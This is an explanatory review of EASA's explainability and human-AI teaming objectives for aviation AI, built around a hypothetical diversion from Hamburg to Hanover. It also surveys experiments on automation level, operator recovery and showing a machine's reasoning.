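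The exemption for Level 1A is the most questionable entry in the table. EASA justifies it by saying 1A systems don't change the operator's work. That is plausible for its example of a display that makes nearby traffic easier to see. But a crew that gave up Hanover because of a 1A parking forecast would want to know where the forecast came from and how often such forecasts are wrong.

In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in air traffic control, a simulated copy of UK airspace that can use a learned model to predict aircraft paths. They consider the simulation arguably 1A because it provides information on how a proposed instruction would affect traffic. A controller who withdraws an instruction because of a predicted conflict relies on the model about as much as one who follows a recommendation.

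The exemption also relies on older rules being good enough. For large aeroplanes, certification specification CS 25.1302 calls for flight decks that help crews avoid errors and manage the ones they make. Its guidance covers what a system should show about its own behaviour. Air traffic control has no equivalent. EASA acknowledges that the EU regulation on air traffic services contains no human factors requirements for equipment design, and refers developers to existing assessment methods instead. A forecast from a machine-learning model on a controller's screen could therefore be exempt from the new objectives without being covered by older requirements.

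### What makes an explanation useful

From Level 1B upward, the developer first determines what explanation is needed for each output that bears on the operator's tasks (EXP-10). EASA proposes that a good explanation should be understandable, relevant, timely, valid and at the right level of detail.

An understandable explanation is clear and unambiguous, and the operator can make sense of it during the task (EXP-11). Relevance is a more demanding standard because the operator must be able to use the explanation to assess whether the decision is appropriate (EXP-12). A chart showing that weather counted for 30% of Hanover's score might be accurate and easy to read, but it wouldn't help the crew realise that the airport will be full. According to Ryan, Kairós Aeroespacial intends its FOR-DEC AI to let the crew trace its reasoning. That would satisfy EXP-12 only if crews could use the trace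 to catch a bad recommendation.

EASA suggests several things an explanation might contain:

- the goal of the decision
- the assumptions and context behind the system's training
- the steps in its reasoning, or the weight it gave each factor
- the features of the situation it analysed
- any trade-off it made, for example between cost and risk
- the sources of its data

In the Hamburg diversion, the features and the sources would be the most useful items on EASA's list, because traffic would be missing from both. But the crew would have to notice that it was missing. Every item on the list describes what the system used, and EXP-12 does not ask developers to state what they know the system leaves out.

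The right level of detail depends on the operator's expertise, the situation and the operator's trust in the system (EXP-13). A detailed explanation improves understanding but takes effort to absorb, while a very short one may not give the operator enough information. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this trade-off among controllers who watched two programs direct simulated traffic. Hawk, which follows rules, highlighted the aircraft that constrained its next instruction. Falcon, which uses optimisation, also displayed its complete plans, which the controllers found "a lot to interpret". Hawk's highlighting was still enough for the controllers to spot a mistake, because it showed that the program was treating an aircraft as a constraint when it was catching up with another at only 12 knots.

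EASA's inclusion of trust is harder to defend. EASA observes that operators who trust a system might accept less detail, while those with little trust may ask for more. This plausibly describes what people want, but it would be a poor rule for deciding what to show them, because a crew that trusts the diversion aid too much has the greatest need to see its limits. The same problem could arise under EXP-14, which says that operators should be able to adjust the level of detail where a system allows customisation. EASA also mentions defaults chosen by the designer and automatic adjustment within fixed limits.

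In EXP-17, EASA tells the developer in a single sentence to ensure that each explanation is valid. It suggests ways to achieve the other four attributes, but not this one. This is a serious gap for learned models, which often produce a result without a readable reason, so developers have to add a separate method to supply one. Suppose the screen gives weather as the reason Hanover ranks first, when passenger connections actually decided the ranking. The crew would check the weather, find it acceptable and feel reassured. EASA notes that methods for explaining the model to engineers may also help meet the objectives for operators. A developer could at least test whether the two explanations agree.

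### Timing, emergencies and warnings

Some explanation takes place before the flight. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for what operators learn in training and later use to work out for themselves why the system is doing something. A crew that has seen the diversion aid send every aircraft to the same airport during simulator training will know to ask about traffic. EASA says operators could also learn beforehand how their company has customised the system. For example, pilots should know if their airline has set the aid to favour airports where it has ground staff.

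The developer has to define when each explanation will be available during the flight (EXP-15) and let the operator request more (EXP-16). Information should come before any decision or action that affects the conduct of the flight. In EASA's example, a system able to lower the landing gear has to notify the crew before doing so, because lowering the gear changes the aircraft's performance. Advance notice also avoids startling the crew. Information about long-term strategy can come while the system is acting, but the more an explanation concerns immediate steps, the more important it is to give it beforehand.

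An explanation can also come afterwards, if the operator asks for one then or the developer has a good reason to delay it, such as updating the operator's awareness once the action is complete. The last case EASA gives is an emergency, when it sees "no need or benefit" in a real-time explanation.

That last point conflicts with EASA's guidance on detail, which says operators in time-critical situations need *concise* explanations. Both can be right, depending on what the operator has to do. Nobody can use an explanation during a turn that the system must make within a second to avoid a collision, but a crew with two minutes to approve a diversion needs an explanation to judge it by. EASA doesn't define the boundary between these cases.

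Whether a brief explanation is sufficient depends on whether the designer foresaw the problem. The three words "Traffic not considered" would be enough to make the crew doubt the choice of Hanover, but a designer who realised how much traffic mattered would probably have added it to the ranking. In an emergency that nobody foresaw, a brief explanation contains the facts the designer thought important, which may not include the one the crew needs.

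A system can avoid part of this difficulty by directing the operator to evidence without giving reasons. The EUROCONTROL paper describes FOCUS, a prototype for a single pilot who has been startled, for example by lightning. Startle can disrupt a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds. FOCUS uses a learned model to detect the reaction from signs such as heart rate and breathing. It then compares where the pilot is looking with where the pilot should look under the emergency procedure, and highlights the instrument that needs attention so the pilot can read it and judge. This works because standard procedures already specify what matters, which they rarely do for a choice between airports.

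Two more objectives cover conditions the developer did not design for. A learned model can be relied on only within its "operational design domain", the range of conditions for which the developer built and tested it. EASA expects the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within that range and whether confidence in its output is high enough. Training and instructions must include procedures for responding to the results of this monitoring (EXP-18), and the operator must receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to act (EXP-19).

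These warnings may be the most valuable explanations, but they would not necessarily help with Hanover. They should cover unusual events such as the closure of a major airport. But a monitor that checks only the aid's weather, runway and fuel data could miss the closure, because those data could all look normal that afternoon.

### The Hanover explanation at four levels

At Level 1B, the explanation appears beside the ranking, before the crew decides. It could read: "Hanover first. Usual alternate, good passenger connections, weather slightly better than Berlin. Arriving traffic not considered." The last sentence goes beyond EASA's suggested contents, but it would prompt the crew to ask air traffic control how many flights are heading to Hanover.

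At Level 2A, the software may also start the turn, so the crew must know in time to stop it: "Turning toward Hanover in 30 seconds unless cancelled. Berlin also within reach. Arriving traffic not considered." After the turn, the display would confirm the new route and the fuel expected at landing. Thirty seconds is plenty of time to cancel but hardly enough to find out about parking at Hanover, so the crew would have to cancel first and investigate afterwards.

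At Level 2B, the explanation has to respond to what the crew thinks. If the captain proposes Berlin instead, the virtual co-pilot might answer, "Berlin is possible. Weather is worse but within limits, and passenger connections are poorer. No traffic data for either airport. Request parking information from both?" This gives the captain a comparison of the two airports and a way to settle the disagreement.

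At Level 3A, the supervisor of a cargo flight has not been following the diversion and learns of it from an alert that reads, "Hamburg closed. Flight diverted to Hanover. Expected wait 40 minutes, fuel for 30. Berlin open, within reach for another 8 minutes." The alert has to describe the situation as well as the decision, because the supervisor has less background than any of the crews above. It also depends on data about the queue, which the original aid lacked. Issue 02 says only that the supervisor will need an "appropriate level of explanation or information" and that EASA anticipates further guidance.

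### When the crew and the system disagree

Nine further objectives, HF-01 to HF-09, cover what EASA calls human-AI teaming and apply mainly to Level 2B. The system must first build its own "situation representation" (HF-01), a model of the surroundings, itself and the operator that it can project into the near future. EASA chose this term to avoid personifying AI, but two objectives later it refers to the system's "situation awareness".

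The system then uses this representation to strengthen the operator's awareness with information relevant to the task (HF-02) and to support a shared understanding (HF-03). The operator must be able to correct the representation. For example, a captain who has heard on the radio that Hanover is filling up could tell the virtual co-pilot, which should then take this into account.

Where procedures require a second person to validate a decision, the system must be able to request a cross-check from the operator (HF-04). EASA modelled this on the practice of having one person check another's decision, which catches errors and keeps both people informed. Its guidance on HF-04 extends to Level 2A, where the system's feedback must come early enough for the operator to double-check or veto a decision. HF-09 covers changes in how tasks are divided, such as when the pilot hands over the radio for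 the rest of the flight or asks the system for a single check during a busy moment.

Several objectives require the system to justify its proposals. It has to propose alternatives and support its position (HF-08). In complex but normal situations, it should recognise when the operator's plan is not the best one and propose an improvement, with reasons (HF-05). This is meant to counter the tendency to fixate on a first choice under stress. If the operator refuses the proposal, the system must "process and act upon" the refusal.

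EASA doesn't explain how the system should act on a refusal. If the crew rejects Hanover, the system could remove it from the list, move it down or ask for a reason. Removing it permanently would be a mistake if Berlin then closed, and proposing it again a minute later with nothing changed would waste the crew's attention. Asking for the reason would be best, because the system could use an answer like "Hanover is full" to work out what would have to change before it made sense to propose Hanover again.

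In abnormal situations, the system should identify the problem and share its cause, a way to resolve it and the likely consequences (HF-06). For example, a system that gives spoken instructions to aircraft should be able to detect that its transmitter has failed and that nobody is receiving its instructions. If the solution is to switch the system off, the operator needs to know which functions they will lose. HF-06 also requires the system to process and act on the operator's arguments.

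HF-07 goes furthest. In time-critical situations, the system should detect poor decisions by the operator, raise an alert and offer help. EASA suggests the system could recognise such situations from the phase of flight, the pace of the operator's inputs or stress in the operator's voice. It would then compare the likely outcome of the operator's decision with those of the alternatives and suggest a better one while there is still time to carry it out.

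EASA says that a decision can be judged only by the information available to the person who made it. But the system bases its comparison on its own representation, which may lack something the operator knows. Suppose a stressed captain quickly chooses Berlin because Hanover will be full. A system without traffic data would classify this as a hurried choice of the second-best airport and raise an alert. The captain would then have to spend time defending a good decision. The system's duty to accept arguments helps only if the captain has time to make one. HF-07 does not let the system overrule the captain, which limits the damage.

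### How the guidance compares with two research models

The three-part transparency model summarised earlier comes from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* describes the model's three levels, which are unrelated to EASA's levels. Level 1 shows the agent's current actions and plans, such as a route to Hanover. Level 2 shows its reasoning, including good connections and better weather. Level 3 shows the outcomes it projects, such as landing with 50 minutes of fuel.

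EASA's suggested contents for an explanation (EXP-12) cover the first two of these levels well but omit the third, projected outcomes, which appear only in the teaming objectives HF-05 and HF-06. A developer who followed the list for a 1B diversion aid would describe how the aid chose Hanover but might never show the conditions expected there on arrival. EASA calls the list a first set of criteria, so it could easily add projections.

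A later paper, *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, argues that once agents become teammates, they and humans have to be transparent to each other. EASA's Level 2B is similar in that the system's representation includes the operator's state.

Endsley, like the National Academies, separates live displays from explanations of past results. She discusses both in *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023) and in a related talk, *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, where she ties displays to situation awareness and explanations to the mental model people build of a system. EASA puts both under one heading, so a developer could work hard on explaining past decisions and still leave the crew without the live information they need.

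For the Hamburg crew, her distinction sensibly suggests showing arriving traffic on the screen and using training and debriefings to explain how the ranking works. It fits Level 2B less well, because when a pilot and a virtual co-pilot disagree about where to land, the reasons have to be available before the decision is made.

### Who needs an explanation at Level 3B

EASA sees no need for operational explainability at Level 3B because there is no operator. This follows from EASA's definitions, but other people still have to deal with the aircraft. If an unsupervised cargo flight is circling near Hanover with little fuel, the controller there needs to know whether it will keep circling, declare an emergency or leave for Berlin.

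Specialists also need explanations before and after the flight. In Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, Guillaume Soudain of EASA said of the agency's first concept paper that no level would "fully escape human oversight" and that full oversight of the design phase was mandatory. Certifiers would have to understand why the system diverts as it does before approving it, and investigators would need a record if the aircraft ran out of fuel. Under the delegated oversight described in *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the independent monitoring system would also need information, given as data and limits it could check automatically.

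The controller at Hanover fits neither of EASA's categories. EASA counts controllers as operators of their own systems, but presumably not of other people's aircraft, and the explanations meant for engineers and investigators would be too technical or would arrive too late. On an ordinary flight, the controller could ask the crew what they intended to do. At Level 3B, the developer would have to provide some other way to get an answer.

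## Experiments on how much of the task the machine does

EASA expects that operators will lose track of a system's logic as it gains authority. Psychologists have tested a broader version of this idea since the 1990s. They predict that when a machine takes over more of a task, workload falls and routine performance improves, but the operator loses situation awareness and recovers less well when the machine fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

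Hardly any of these experiments used a learned model. Most used simulated aids that failed when the researchers had scripted them to, and the main nuclear experiments used software that helped crews follow written procedures.

### The trade-off and two early tests

The degree of automation rises when a machine performs a later one of Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions or does more of the same one. A display that ranks airports, with Hanover at the top, is therefore more automated than one that only collects weather reports. The scale gives only a partial order, so it can't be used to tell whether a display that does all of the analysis is more or less automated than one that does little analysis but suggests an airport.

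Giving a crew a ranking of airports is supposed to reduce both its workload and its knowledge of the airports, because the crew examines them less closely. Comparing airports by hand requires the crew to look at the weather, runways and fuel, which helps it remember them. With a ranking, it can skip this work and spend the time on the radio.

Even if the prediction is right, more automation may be worthwhile. Suppose each success brings a benefit B, each failure brings extra harm C, and the machine fails with probability p. More automation is worthwhile when (1 − p) × B is greater than p × C. If the machine fails once in 1,000 diversions, more automation is worthwhile as long as the extra harm from a failure is less than 999 times the benefit of a success. But C may rise as p falls, because people who rarely see the machine fail check it less and may recover worse when it does.

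In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored knowledge, and then made the program fail. People who had worked with more automation had lower awareness and took longer to decide after the failure. Both effects were smaller at intermediate levels of automation. Rated workload did not differ between levels.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested a wider range of levels on a task with changing conditions. They too hoped that intermediate levels would keep people involved. This time, both routine performance and awareness improved with more automation, while recovery had almost no consistent relationship with the degree of automation. Endsley also led the earlier experiment, but the results of the two differ on half of the prediction.

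### Eighteen experiments combined

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments had reported effect sizes, so they ranked the conditions within each experiment and treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They calculated Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (more automation always goes with a lower score) to +1 (more automation always goes with a higher score), and averaged it across experiments.

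| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | With more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | Better |
| Performance after a failure | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | Lower, though two experiments found the reverse |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower, though two experiments found the reverse |

The result for routine performance is solid. The result for awareness only just reached statistical significance and the one for workload narrowly missed it, even though the team used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Tau measures how consistently two things go together rather than how large the effect is, so a tau of −0.34 could mean that operators recover half a second later or a minute later. Counting non-significant differences as ties probably hid some real effects, since many of the experiments were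 small.

The team's most influential conclusion was that people become much more vulnerable to failures once a machine takes over some or all of the choice. In the six experiments comparing aids that only analysed information with aids that selected an action, tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a failure. Where recovery is a serious concern, the team recommended keeping operators at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions. They found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks.

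In EASA's scheme, this boundary falls between Levels 1A and 1B. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* places the largest jump much higher, between 2B and 3, where the operator gives up authority. If the meta-analysis is right, a simple list with Hanover at the top is on the risky side of the boundary, even though the crew still makes every decision.

The figure of −0.90 is less well supported than it looks because, judging by the results listed for each experiment, only two of the six measured recovery, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin. One was *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), which also had some of the strongest results for the trade-off as a whole. The boundary makes psychological sense, but other researchers needed to test it on other tasks.

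### An aid that highlights conflicts and one that resolves them

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared two aids, one on each side of the boundary. In the study, 204 students at the University of Western Australia used a simplified air traffic control display. Each student accepted aircraft entering a block of airspace, handed them off as they left, and looked for conflicts, which were pairs of aircraft that would come within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The map typically showed eight aircraft, all holding their height and speed, so students had to find two at the same height on converging paths and judge how close they would pass. To resolve a conflict, the student clicked on both aircraft, and one of them then climbed 1,000 feet.

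After training all the students to do this by hand, the researchers randomly gave half of them a highlighting aid. It coloured every pair of aircraft at the same height on converging paths, including pairs that would pass safely, so the student still had to judge each one. The other half had an aid that resolved conflicts. As soon as the student accepted the second aircraft of a conflicting pair, it instructed one of the two to climb and logged the action.

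Three half-hour sessions included 30 conflicts. Both aids handled 24 of them correctly (80% reliability) and missed the same six without warning.

Students with the resolving aid took 12.1 seconds longer than those with the highlighting aid to deal with the conflicts it missed, a moderate effect of just under half a standard deviation (d = 0.46). An aircraft at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the required horizontal separation. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they caught. Students with the highlighting aid intervened unnecessarily more often (d = 0.63), presumably because they were still judging near misses.

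So the resolving aid harmed speed but not accuracy. It was also expected to bring relief, but workload was only slightly lower, a difference that could have been chance (p = .08), and fatigue was the same. Trust differed most, and was much higher with the resolving aid (d = 0.95), although both aids failed equally often. No group worked without an aid in the main sessions, so the experiment can't show whether highlighting also harmed performance.

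### Workload, fatigue and an inconsistent result on trust

Griffiths and colleagues also wanted to know whether an operator's state could predict a poor recovery. They paused the task every three minutes and asked the students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. For each missed conflict, they compared the two ratings before it with the student's own average.

A one-point rise in workload reduced the odds of catching a missed conflict by a factor of 1.75, and a one-point rise in fatigue reduced them by a factor of 1.40. People who were more tired than the rest of the group also caught fewer conflicts, though this effect was small. In the two groups combined, neither workload nor fatigue predicted how quickly the students responded.

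Even with the resolving aid, students did worse when they felt busier than usual. A controller in that position might be too busy to check the machine. These results count against some explanations of the trade-off that are based on underload, the idea that people stop paying attention because the machine leaves them too little to do.

The result on trust contradicts the team's 2022 experiment, which tested 102 students with the same resolving aid. In that experiment, students recovered more slowly after their trust had risen, especially if they already trusted the aid more than most people did. For those high-trust students, each extra point of trust went with a delay of about ten seconds, which fits the usual account of complacency. In the 2025 experiment, trust made no difference to recovery with the resolving aid. With the highlighting aid, each extra point of trust raised the odds of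 catching a missed conflict by a factor of 1.54.

Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rising trust may reflect a better sense of what the aid will do. A student who has learned that the highlighting aid colours every converging pair at the same height can trust it to do that and still judge each pair separately. This is plausible, but nobody assigned the students a level of trust, so those who were coping well may have trusted the aid more as a result. Either way, a designer shouldn't assume that making operators more suspicious will improve their recovery.

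The earlier result on fatigue also failed to replicate. In 2022, students who were generally fresh had responded faster as they became more tired. The two experiments drew on similar students and used the same resolving aid, so the discrepancy suggests that these links between an operator's state and recovery are unreliable. The difference between the two aids is better supported, because the researchers assigned the aids at random and earlier experiments had found the same pattern.

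### Evidence from nuclear control rooms

Licensed nuclear operators did not behave as the trade-off predicts in an experiment reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). In a simulator of a whole power plant, crews ran test procedures on a pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three increasingly automated versions of a computerised procedure system. During the tests, a valve failed to close. Awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the researchers found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled the fault.

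This was one of four simulator studies that they reanalysed for a 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. In another, at a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. According to the slides, the participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, worked alone and didn't have to use the procedure system, although a later table lists them as licensed operators. In a third study, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. Experts identified 17 moments when a crew had probably lost touch with the plant, but Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected drop in performance was absent.

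*Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* also questioned the meta-analysis's reliance on students, since only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. Those four tested airline pilots, air traffic controllers and two groups of military personnel, and none found a significant loss of awareness or a significantly worse recovery. But only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured recovery, and only three of the four measured awareness, so they provide little evidence either way.

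Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their main objection is that the valve stuck but the procedure system kept working, so crews never had to manage without the system or notice that it was wrong. A more automated procedure system might well help a crew find a stuck valve. A test of the prediction would have needed the procedure system to stop working or suggest a wrong step.

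This objection seems right for a case like Hanover, where the aid's own advice is bad. But trouble often starts in the equipment beneath the automation, so designers also need to know how well crews handle equipment faults. In the nuclear experiment, crews showed no sign of handling these faults worse when software did more of the procedure.

Wickens and colleagues also doubt the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators judged which plant readings had been important, which is different from knowing what the readings were. A crew diverting from Hamburg could know that parking at Hanover matters but not know that none is left. A test like SAGAT would check whether they knew none was left. In their slides, Jamieson and Skraaning defend the measure on the grounds that it picked up differences between scenarios and worked well in another experiment at the same laboratory. That suggests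 it measures something real, though perhaps not what an operator needs to catch a failure.

Only eight crews took part, so the lack of a significant effect on performance can't rule out a moderate one. The researchers also had no measure of routine performance, so they could not test whether benefits and costs rise together. The operators' own ratings supported the trade-off, with crews reporting more trouble staying involved as the automation increased. This effect was statistically significant, but Jamieson and Skraaning discounted it because performance had not changed. People can misjudge their own performance, but experienced operators may also notice a loss of control before it leads to an error.

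The nuclear work weakens the claim that the trade-off applies everywhere, but it doesn't show that expertise prevents it. Wickens and colleagues themselves say that whether it applies to complex work is an open question. *Impact of Automation*, a study by Balfe and colleagues of railway signalling, another complex control environment, supports one part of the prediction. It found that perceived workload fell as automation increased, even when operations were disrupted. Performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation, although a middle level offered much of the benefit.

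Another difficulty in applying the results to real work is that the degree of automation may be hard to determine. In the fourth study in their presentation, Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check how experts had graded the automation in six realistic plant scenarios. They counted how many automatic devices were active and for how long, and found that they could justify almost any grading by choosing a different formula. According to an FAA report they quote, several airlines wrote policies that treated cockpit automation as a ladder of levels, then revised them after finding that pilots combine the autopilot, automatic thrust and other functions in ways that don't form a ladder.

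### Taking over from an automated car

Researchers have timed far more takeovers in cars than in aircraft. In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 129 studies of takeover time. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when a sound or vibration alerted them, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They took longer when they were holding a device or doing another task they had to look at.

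In many of these studies, drivers received a request to take over, but the aids in the Western Australian experiments and the Hanover ranking failed silently. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020) describes a simulator experiment on such failures. The researchers graded each failure by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing, and tested drivers with and without an extra mental task. This grading is useful for comparing failures because it separates the time a person needs from the time available. For the Hamburg crew, the equivalent would be the time until they could no longer reach Berlin.

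Newer work hasn't settled how partial automation affects drivers' workload. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies find an unsuitable level of workload, while others find about the same level as in manual driving. Part of the reason may be that automation allows drivers to look away but doesn't make them do so. A driver who keeps watching the road has much the same mental work as before, apart from the steering.

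Takeover times from cars are a poor guide to how long a pilot or controller would need. A driver usually has to brake or steer within seconds, and can see the reason through the windscreen. A controller may have minutes, but must first find the two aircraft in conflict and then wait for a crew to follow an instruction. The factors that lengthen a takeover in cars are more likely to apply to aviation than the times themselves.

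### What students and frequent failures do to the results

Using students is partly a weakness, but it lets researchers recruit 204 participants and detect an effect they would miss with eight crews. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run three large experiments to learn how novices can be used to study control room operators' work. The NRC wanted enough realism for the results to be relevant and enough control to collect data systematically.

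Expertise could change the trade-off in either direction. An experienced controller can recognise a conflict at a glance and may recover quickly if the aid fails, however much of the task it was doing. But that controller may also have seen the aid work correctly for years, and so have more reason to stop checking it than a student who has used it for an afternoon. Comparing students and experts on the same task would help, though it would not show the effect of years of use unless the experts had already worked with the aid for a long time.

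Short sessions also can't detect gradual loss of skill. The Western Australian students had learned to resolve conflicts by hand earlier the same day, so their results can't show whether controllers become slower after months of leaving conflicts to automation.

The number of failures probably matters more. The students saw six failures in 90 minutes, so after the first they would have been watching for another. People often miss the first failure and do better on later ones, which matches the practice effect in the car studies. Experiments with many failures may therefore underestimate how badly pilots respond to a failure they might meet once in several years. The study of nuclear crews had the same problem, because the crews met a faulty valve in one scenario after another.

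*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* points out that researchers need to repeat a failure several times under the same conditions to estimate human response reliably, but that drivers may become highly practised at responding to it. Testing each person on only one failure avoids this problem but requires many more participants.

Failures in experiments also tend to come at random, so participants can learn how often an aid fails but not when to expect a failure. Real automation often fails for reasons that a user could learn. For example, the Hanover ranking is unreliable when many flights need a new airport at the same time. A crew that knew this could trust the ranking on a quiet day and check it when a large airport closed. Experiments with random failures could therefore make recovery look worse than it would be among well-trained crews.

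Recent experiments still have these problems. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026) used more realistic air traffic, with over fifteen aircraft and up to three conflicts at once. Participants worked for eight minutes with high automation, eight with roughly today's tools, and eight with high automation that malfunctioned. Because the malfunctions came last, a difference in that phase could also reflect fatigue or practice. The design is useful for studying how people change over a session, but it is a weak test of the trade-off.

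### Automation that adapts to the operator

If high and low degrees of automation both have drawbacks, a system could switch between them. The NRC defines adaptive automation as a real-time change in the degree of automation, triggered by conditions such as poor performance or high workload. In its review of the subject, the NRC calls this a promising response to lost awareness, complacency and fading manual skills.

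*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* (2019) describes a system that uses brain signals to detect when a controller's vigilance is dropping. At its high level of automation, the system accepts arriving aircraft and resolves predicted conflicts by itself. When vigilance falls, it hands these tasks back to the controller and starts highlighting aircraft that need attention. It uses an eye tracker to highlight any aircraft that has flown 1.5 nautical miles (12 seconds at 450 knots) without the controller looking at it. It also highlights aircraft predicted to come into conflict within a minute.

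The highlighting looks like the most useful part, because it gives an inattentive controller help along with the extra work. Handing back tasks without highlighting would be risky, because the system does so when there is evidence that the controller isn't fully attentive, and traffic may be heavy at the time.

An adaptive system must also switch in the right direction. It should take on more of the task when a controller has too much to do, and hand some back when the controller's attention is drifting. In the data from Griffiths and colleagues, workload and fatigue rose together, so a controller who is both tired and busy could meet the conditions for switching in either direction.

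The same data give little help in choosing between the two aids, because workload, fatigue and trust did not predict recovery differently with each. A change in a student's ratings could warn of a poor recovery without indicating which aid would be better. The researchers mention other responses, such as rescheduling tasks or changing how the system presents information. A control room supervisor who learned that a controller was overloaded could move some of the traffic to a colleague without changing the automation.

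Choosing what to measure is also difficult. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that asking for ratings may not be feasible in operations, and that wearable sensors may not measure mental states reliably. Errors are clearer evidence, but a system that waits for them responds only once the operator is already struggling.

The operator also has to notice each switch in who is doing what. If a system stops resolving conflicts because the controller seems drowsy, and the controller misses the change, nobody is resolving them. A display that makes the change obvious should help, but it gives the operator more to read. In a 2026 experiment, the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory varied how control passed between person and machine and how much the display revealed about the automation. The more revealing displays increased workload and made participants worse at monitoring the system, and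 the effect depended partly on the kind of handover.

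## Experiments on showing the machine's reasoning

If operators lose track of a situation because a machine has taken over the analysis, showing them that analysis might restore some of their awareness. EASA relies on this idea when it asks for explanations that make up for the insight operators lose at higher AI levels. In the Hamburg diversion, seeing the analysis would let the crew work quickly from a ranked list and still know enough to doubt Hanover. But a display takes time to read, and if the advice is bad, presenting the case for it well may only make it more persuasive.

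Researchers have mostly tested showing the machine's reasoning with simulated aids whose mistakes they scripted, so the reasons on the screen came from a simple calculation rather than a learned model.

### What the reviews found

In a 2022 review, van de Merwe and colleagues looked for studies that compared more and less transparent versions of automation in safety-critical work. Their search covered two decades and found 17 studies, the oldest from 2014. Nine were military, and only two concerned civil aviation. Twelve used students or other lay participants, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The effect of greater transparency depended on what people had to do with the automation.

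| Participants' task | Studies | Awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering proposals | 6 | Measured once, with a mixed result | No change | Usually better judgments, with mixed effects on speed |
| Supervising and stepping in | 5 | Better or unchanged | Usually lower | Usually better, but worse in one nuclear experiment |
| Only watching | 6 | Better in some studies, unchanged in others | Mixed | Hardly measured |

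Nine of the 17 studies measured situation awareness. Some found that transparency improved it, others found no effect, and none found a decline. The content of the display seems to have mattered. People supervising uncrewed aircraft had better awareness when the screen showed changes to an aircraft's flight path. In another study, a robot's messages reported an obstacle on one side and a turn to the other. Adding "in order to avoid a collision", which people could already have guessed, made no difference.

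The results also depended on how situation awareness was measured. In a study of helicopter crews working with uncrewed aircraft, SAGAT questions showed a benefit that participants' own SART ratings did not show.

These studies compared more transparency with less. Without a comparison to people doing the job with less automation, the results can't show that transparency restores what automation removed.

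*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) summarises two narrative reviews and a meta-analysis, *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023). According to this summary, performance typically improved when a display gave the automation's reasons, particularly when people were responding to suggestions, though some experiments found no improvement and a few found harm. The three reviews presumably cover many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

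### Choosing between two uncrewed vehicles

One series of experiments is large and consistent enough to examine closely. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) began the series by asking participants to direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, software proposed a preferred plan and an alternative. In three of every eight missions, the preferred plan was wrong because the software's calculation left out something, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence, much like the Hanover problem.

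*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes the three displays. The simplest gave only the plan. The next added the reasons for it, such as speed and coverage, in a text box and a wheel-shaped chart. The fullest also marked what was uncertain, with statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". Participants accepted the right plan about 76% of the time with the simplest display, 87% with reasons and 89% with both reasons and uncertainty. The last two figures did not differ significantly, so most of the improvement came from adding the reasons.

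Mercado and colleagues found that overall performance and trust rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not. But each participant completed only eight missions per display, so each person's rate of rejecting wrong plans was based on only three decisions per display.

Psychologists at the University of Western Australia then developed a version with many more missions. A student sees a map with two vehicles and has to send the better one to a search area. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, and lower is better. Weightings such as 45%, 45% and 10% give the importance of each score. Symbols on a vehicle's route mark conditions, such as rain, that change its scores. An aid recommends one vehicle, and the student accepts or refuses. The displays differ in how much of the aid's calculation they show:

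- Low transparency shows a table with taller rows for the scores that carry more weight.
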